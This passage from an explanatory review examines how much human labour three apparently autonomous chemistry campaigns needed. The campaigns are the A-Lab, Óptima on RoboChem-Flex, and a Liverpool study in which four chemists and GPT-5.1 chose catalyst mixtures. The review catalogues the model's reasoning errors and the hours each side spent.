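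The claim that a material is new to the platform is weaker but still useful. The models that propose recipes had no data on the targets, so a success shows that they can generalise from related compounds. Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ failed this test because the team had mistakenly included it in the training data, and they removed it from the paper. The critics had instead objected that the same composition belonged to a series of disordered compounds reported in 1970.

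That left 40 reported successes. The team refined the diffraction patterns for these by hand and confirmed the A-Lab's conclusion for 36. They classed the other four as inconclusive because X-ray diffraction alone could not distinguish them from other known phases. The paper's text does not name the four, which appear only in its chart of outcomes. Reviewers assessed the new analysis after publication.

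Leeman and colleagues also write about 36 successes, but they are counting the majority products in the original data, including the two that needed human help. The 36 in the correction all come from the autonomous campaign and can include compounds that made up less than half of the sample.

The re-analysis meets one of the critics' main demands. For each pattern, Szymanski and colleagues checked whether any known phase other than the target could explain the peaks and, if so, compared how well the two fitted. They report that in all 36 cases a satisfactory fit was possible only with the target included. They also published the refined patterns and structure files, so other crystallographers can check the fits without copying points from a figure.

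Leeman and colleagues published their analysis almost two years before the correction, so it does not address the new refinements. These may well resolve some of their 18 complaints about poor fitting, since a person who includes the by-products in a fit will usually explain more of the peaks. The re-analysis confirmed 90% of the reported successes but does not give the share of reported failures that were correct, so the 90% figure would not reflect a target that went undetected among the by-products of a failed run.

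The correction does not settle whether the atoms were ordered. The re-analysis compared the target with other phases and counted a disordered version as the target, so it can confirm a compound without showing that the predicted arrangement formed. For some compounds, the data lacked the information needed to show this. The peak that would show ordering in MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ lies outside the scan, and tin and antimony are nearly indistinguishable in the data.

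The composition of many products is also uncertain. The team estimated the composition of suspected solid solutions from atomic spacing. This method works well for Mg₃NiO₄ because chemists know the whole series, but it is less dependable for a complex phosphate in which several elements can mix and reference values are missing.

New measurements could answer these questions. Electron microscopy could show whether chromium and titanium occur in the same grains. Neutron diffraction can distinguish some neighbouring elements that X-rays cannot, and a diffraction scan that started a few degrees lower would test the claim for MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄. The A-Lab makes several grams of each product, and its software prompts an operator to store every sample at the end of a run. If the powders from 2023 still exist and have not degraded, researchers could measure them without repeating the syntheses.

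## How much human work the autonomous runs needed

The A-Lab's corrected success count depends on 40 diffraction patterns that people refined by hand. The paper reporting that count says the campaign proceeded "with minimal human intervention", and Wu and colleagues use the same phrase for the most autonomous laboratories in operation. The phrase could describe a laboratory where machines did nearly all the work or one where people did a lot of work that nobody counted.

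### What the autonomy levels grade

Wu and colleagues describe a five-level scale modelled on the automation levels for self-driving cars: assisted operation, partial autonomy, conditional autonomy, high autonomy and full autonomy. They place the A-Lab at the fourth level, high autonomy, along with a few other platforms such as the robot scientist Adam.

A car with conditional automation needs a driver ready to take over when alerted, while a highly automated car must reach a safe state without the driver, for example by pulling over. The A-Lab roughly meets the stricter standard, because AlabOS pauses a faulty task while the other stations keep working. However, somebody still had to clear the fault before the task could continue. The automation level also doesn't depend on how often people have to intervene, so a laboratory that stops once a month can have the same level as one that stops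 twice a day.

A single grade also combines traits that don't always go together. *AI for Science in Space* separates a system's authority to make scientific decisions, the range of physical actions it can perform, and its dependence on outside support. The A-Lab had a lot of authority over recipes and a modest range of actions, and it depended heavily on people for supplies and repairs. Coscientist wrote its own protocols, but people carried its plates between instruments. *AI for Science in Space* recommends that anyone who claims autonomous execution state what people contributed, and it proposes counting the burden of interventions over a whole campaign.

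### Assisted and unassisted operating time

In *Nature Communications* in 2024, Volk and Abolhasani proposed that laboratories report two demonstrated operating times, among other metrics. The unassisted time is how long a platform has actually run without human help, and the assisted time is how long it has run with people refilling and maintaining it. Neither includes estimates of how long the platform could run in principle.

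The A-Lab ran for 17 days with human help. Its unassisted run time would be far shorter, since the exception rates in the AlabOS paper imply about two stoppages a day. The figure would also depend on what counts as the end of a run. If a run ends whenever any task needs a person, the A-Lab could rarely have run for a full day. If it ends only when the whole laboratory is idle, the A-Lab might have run for several days, until it ran out of clean sample holders or powder.

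Supplies can set a firm limit on how long a laboratory runs without human help. In a catalysis campaign at the University of Liverpool, described below, people replaced the stock solutions every four days, or sooner if one ran out. The campaign could not have run unassisted for much longer than four days at a time, however reliable the robot was.

Operating time doesn't measure how much help a platform received or whether its results were right. Assisted operating time is the same whether a technician spends five minutes a day refilling supplies or stays in the room throughout. A platform can also run for days without help while a faulty detector spoils every measurement.

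### The mobile robotic chemist of 2020

Burger and colleagues described an early benchmark from Andrew Cooper's group at Liverpool in *Nature* in 2020. The group's robot drove between laboratory stations and searched for mixtures that produce hydrogen under light. According to Chemistry World, it started from five hypotheses and ran 688 experiments in eight days. That is 86 a day, about four times the A-Lab's rate.

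These figures measure throughput, not how many of the 192 hours the robot worked or how often somebody stepped in, so they don't establish how long it ran unassisted. They are also only loosely comparable with the A-Lab's, because heating powders for four hours takes longer than shining light on a vial.

The 2020 robot's measurements were also easier, because it ran one type of reaction and used gas chromatography, which separates the gases in a sample and measures the amount of each. Cooper told Chemistry World that photocatalysis gives two numbers, hydrogen and oxygen production, and contrasted this with interpreting a diffraction pattern. Simple measurements need less human checking, so the robot's independence came partly from the choice of problem.

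### Who did what

The table lists the human tasks in three campaigns. The Óptima column covers the flow-chemistry work on RoboChem-Flex.

| Task | A-Lab | Óptima on RoboChem-Flex | Liverpool catalysis campaign, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | People set the screening rules and picked the targets | The operator set the objectives and supplied the list of reagents and ranges | People chose the components, wrote the prompts and collected background files |
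| Loading, refilling and cleaning | People loaded powders, vials and crucibles, refilled powders and cleaned sample holders | A technician certified the vial layout, and people prepared the hardware | People made the catalyst particles and the stock solutions |
| Clearing faults | People cleared hardware exceptions | People made the physical repairs | People restarted failed batches |
| Approving steps | Software chose the recipes | The operator inspected requests and decided whether to repeat doubtful runs | People rewrote the instructions during the campaign |
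| Checking results | People analysed poor fits and later re-refined every reported success | The operator asked the agent to investigate a zero yield | People found a saturated detector, read the model's reasoning and repeated the best mixtures |

Szymanski and colleagues automated part of the first task. Their screening program searches the Materials Project once a person has specified the elements, the atmosphere and the stability limits. The team excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, as well as sulfides and other materials that are hard to handle. People still made the final selection, based on which starting powders were readily available.

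The most important A-Lab entry may be the manual analysis of poor fits. The paper doesn't report how many patterns people analysed because of poor fits, or whether their results went back to the software that chose the next recipe. Szymanski and colleagues say that the later re-refinement of the successes played no part in the A-Lab's decisions, but they don't say this about the poor fits. If people corrected those patterns during the campaign, some of the A-Lab's decisions relied on human analysis. If they corrected them afterwards, the loop was autonomous but may have acted on wrong results.

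Óptima's safeguards require a person by design, since RoboBridge doesn't let chemistry begin until a technician has certified the vial layout. This takes little time and prevents a fault that no software check could detect, because a list of vial positions can be valid while the vials are in the wrong places.

The operator did more than the high-level oversight and necessary physical work that Möller and colleagues describe. According to their own record, the operator sent 69 messages over five days and eight hours, or about 2.7 for each of the 26 runs. Some were probably ordinary questions about progress, so the count overstates the interventions. But the operator also asked the agent to investigate the first run's zero yield and decided whether to repeat runs whose analysis had failed. The platform was in use for only 34 of the campaign's 128 hours, so the campaign's length is a poor measure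 of endurance.

People often repeat the experiments themselves when a result matters. *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* (Buntz, June 2026) describes a system that improved a difficult coupling reaction in microlitre-scale tests. Human chemists then repeated representative reactions by hand at a larger scale. This is good practice, but it means that confidence in the result rests partly on human labour that a throughput figure would not include.

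### Chemists and GPT-5.1 on the same catalyst problem

In 2026, Cooper's group returned to hydrogen production and compared human and machine reasoning directly. In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues used a mobile robot to mix up to ten ingredients in a vial, illuminate it with artificial sunlight and measure the hydrogen produced. The 25 available ingredients included four types of nanoCOF (light-absorbing particles of a porous organic material), 12 inorganic powders, a platinum salt, ascorbic acid and several detergents.

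The robot ran 16 vials per batch. After each batch, GPT-5.1 received the results, wrote hypotheses about them and proposed the next 16 mixtures. It also had ten background files on the materials and the literature.

GPT-5.1 chose the first 23 batches, or 368 experiments. The team then started separate searches from copies of these results. Four chemists chose ten more batches, or 160 experiments, and GPT-5.1 chose the same number in each of two runs. At the end, the team made the best mixture from each search 15 more times, because the searches had not repeated their best mixtures equally often.

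| Search | Different mixtures tried | Average rate (µmol of hydrogen per hour) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists | 88 | 126 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1, first run | 75 | 117 | 17 |
| GPT-5.1, second run | 64 | 103 | 15 |

The chemists' mixture was the best on average. Its lead of 9 over the first GPT-5.1 run has a standard error of about 5, so chance could plausibly explain it. Its lead of 23 over the second run is more than five standard errors and almost certainly real. The chemists' mixture also varied least between repeats.

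The comparison has one human team and two machine runs, and the two runs differed from each other by more than the first run differed from the chemists. Another human team might have done better or worse. The chemists were a strong team that included the leader of a group that has worked on this reaction for years, while GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model.

The clearest difference between the chemists and GPT-5.1 was how broadly they searched. When the comparison began, the best recipe used the second of the four nanoCOFs with platinum, ascorbic acid and the detergent SDS. The chemists first tried the same recipe with the other three nanoCOFs, three times each, and the fourth became the basis of their winning mixture. Yeow and colleagues also restarted GPT-5.1 from the same point 20 times, without running the experiments it proposed. Of its 320 proposals, 194 kept the old four-ingredient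 combination and only two used the combination that the chemists eventually found best. In the real runs, GPT-5.1 did try the fourth nanoCOF, and its best mixture in the first run combined it with the second.

The chemists used all 16 vials of their last batch to retest their three best mixtures. This took a tenth of their budget but protected them from picking a winner because of one lucky reading.

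The same group had reported more favourable results for language models a few months earlier. In *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that a language model working alone did best when it chose one experiment at a time. In the catalysis campaign, the model had to choose 16 at once, which suits a robot that processes racks. This may have put the model at a disadvantage, although the chemists also had to work in batches.

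### The errors that people found

Yeow and colleagues published a log of the main mistakes in GPT-5.1's reasoning. They rated three as major, because those affected later experiments, and five as moderate, because those were corrected in the next batch.

The first major error came before any experiment, when GPT-5.1 treated the platinum salt as pure platinum. Platinum makes up only about 40% of the salt's mass, so the mixtures contained less than half the platinum GPT-5.1 had calculated. No software flagged the error, because the volumes were valid. The team found the same error in most of the restarts in which GPT-5.1 attempted the calculation.

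In a second error, GPT-5.1 described the region around its best mixture as a plateau, although halving the detergent, SDS, had cut hydrogen production by almost half. It identified the effect only after four more batches.

The error that wasted the most experiments occurred when GPT-5.1 lost track of the current best recipe. The team had shortened the illumination from 60 to 15 minutes, and the best recipe at 15 minutes used 1.25 millilitres of platinum solution. In the sixth batch of the ten-batch comparison, GPT-5.1 went back to the best recipe from the 60-minute experiments, which used 0.5 millilitres. This affected the last four batches, or 64 of the 160 experiments. The team rolled the campaign back and reran those four batches with new instructions, and the table shows the rerun results.

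The mistake then recurred twice, and all 16 vials of the final batch used the old amount. This is graded moderate in the log, meaning the next batch corrected it, but no batch followed. Yeow and colleagues attribute the lapses to the limited amount of text GPT-5.1 can consider at once and to failures of its data-analysis code tool.

In the second run, the analysis failed at four of the ten batches. People restarted it each time, so the run's score of 103 also depended on human supervision.

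People also found a fault in the measurement. When a vial produced a lot of hydrogen, the chromatograph's detector saturated and the hydrogen peak split in two. As a result, the best mixtures in the first 20 batches looked more alike than they were. A split peak appeared in sample 142, but the team changed the illumination time only after 320 experiments. GPT-5.1 received only the area of each peak, so it could not have detected the split. After the change, the team needed three more batches to establish new reference values.

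The campaign did automate one useful check. The robot weighed what it dispensed, and GPT-5.1 received the actual amounts alongside the intended ones. The amount was off by a full dosing step or more in 28% of powder doses and 0.3% of liquid doses. The model could therefore take a bad powder dose into account without anyone looking at the vial.

Simple programs could have caught some of the other errors. GPT-5.1 once proposed a batch identical to the previous one. A script could have compared the two batches and asked for confirmation, since the instructions allowed deliberate repeats. Another script could have listed the best recipes for the current illumination time before every batch. Catching the platinum error would have required checking the chemistry.

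### Counting the hours

Möller and colleagues cite this campaign as an example of human reasoning becoming a bottleneck. Human reasoning took 34.7 person-hours, while the agent needed about one hour and achieved twice the experimental throughput. Over 160 experiments, that averages 13 minutes of human reasoning and about 20 seconds of agent reasoning per experiment.

The figure for human work comes from a log with 26 entries between 23 March and 10 April 2026. The log's caption gives 320 experiments, but that must be an error, because ten batches of 16 make 160, and the campaign's total of 912 experiments adds up only with 160.

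The total of 34.65 hours is also the sum of a column headed "Time (h)", although many entries list two to four people. The total is correct if each entry already combines everybody's time. A lunchtime discussion among three people, listed as 1.5 hours, would then have lasted a plausible half hour. If each entry is instead the length of the meeting, the true total is about 87 person-hours. The first reading seems more likely, but the log doesn't have enough detail to confirm it.

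The comparison covers only the time spent choosing experiments. It leaves out the work both approaches needed, such as making nanoCOFs and stock solutions, and the time spent supervising GPT-5.1. The team read and annotated its logs for every phase, diagnosed the lapses, rewrote its instructions and restarted failed analyses. That supervision should count toward GPT-5.1's total, and it could easily exceed one hour.

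The saving was probably still large, since even ten hours of supervision would have been less than a third of the chemists' time. But the chemists' extra hours produced a better and more consistent mixture. The flow-chemistry campaign had a similar trade-off. Óptima used less than half the starting material of a human-directed campaign and cost 13% less overall, but its best yield was 58.8%. The human-directed campaign reached 70.9%, or 63.9% when the two are compared at the same spending on consumables.

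### Testing the phrase "minimal human intervention"

Calling the human work in the A-Lab's run minimal is fair for choosing recipes. Software selected 353 recipes in 17 days, which would have taken people many hours by hand. The description is much less accurate for the laboratory work, which included loading, refilling, cleaning and perhaps two calls a day to deal with stoppages. Szymanski and colleagues don't report the total hours, so nobody can check whether the amount was minimal.

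The Liverpool campaign shows that counting interventions is not enough either. Few of its interventions took long, and restarting a failed batch probably takes minutes. But one decision, to shorten the illumination, changed the conditions of every later experiment, and it depended on somebody looking at a chromatogram that the software had reduced to a single number. A useful record would therefore list each intervention with its duration, its reason and the runs it affected. Of the three campaigns in the table, the Liverpool one comes closest to this, because its team logged the chemists' hours and the model's errors. The comparison lacks only a similar log of the hours spent supervising the model.
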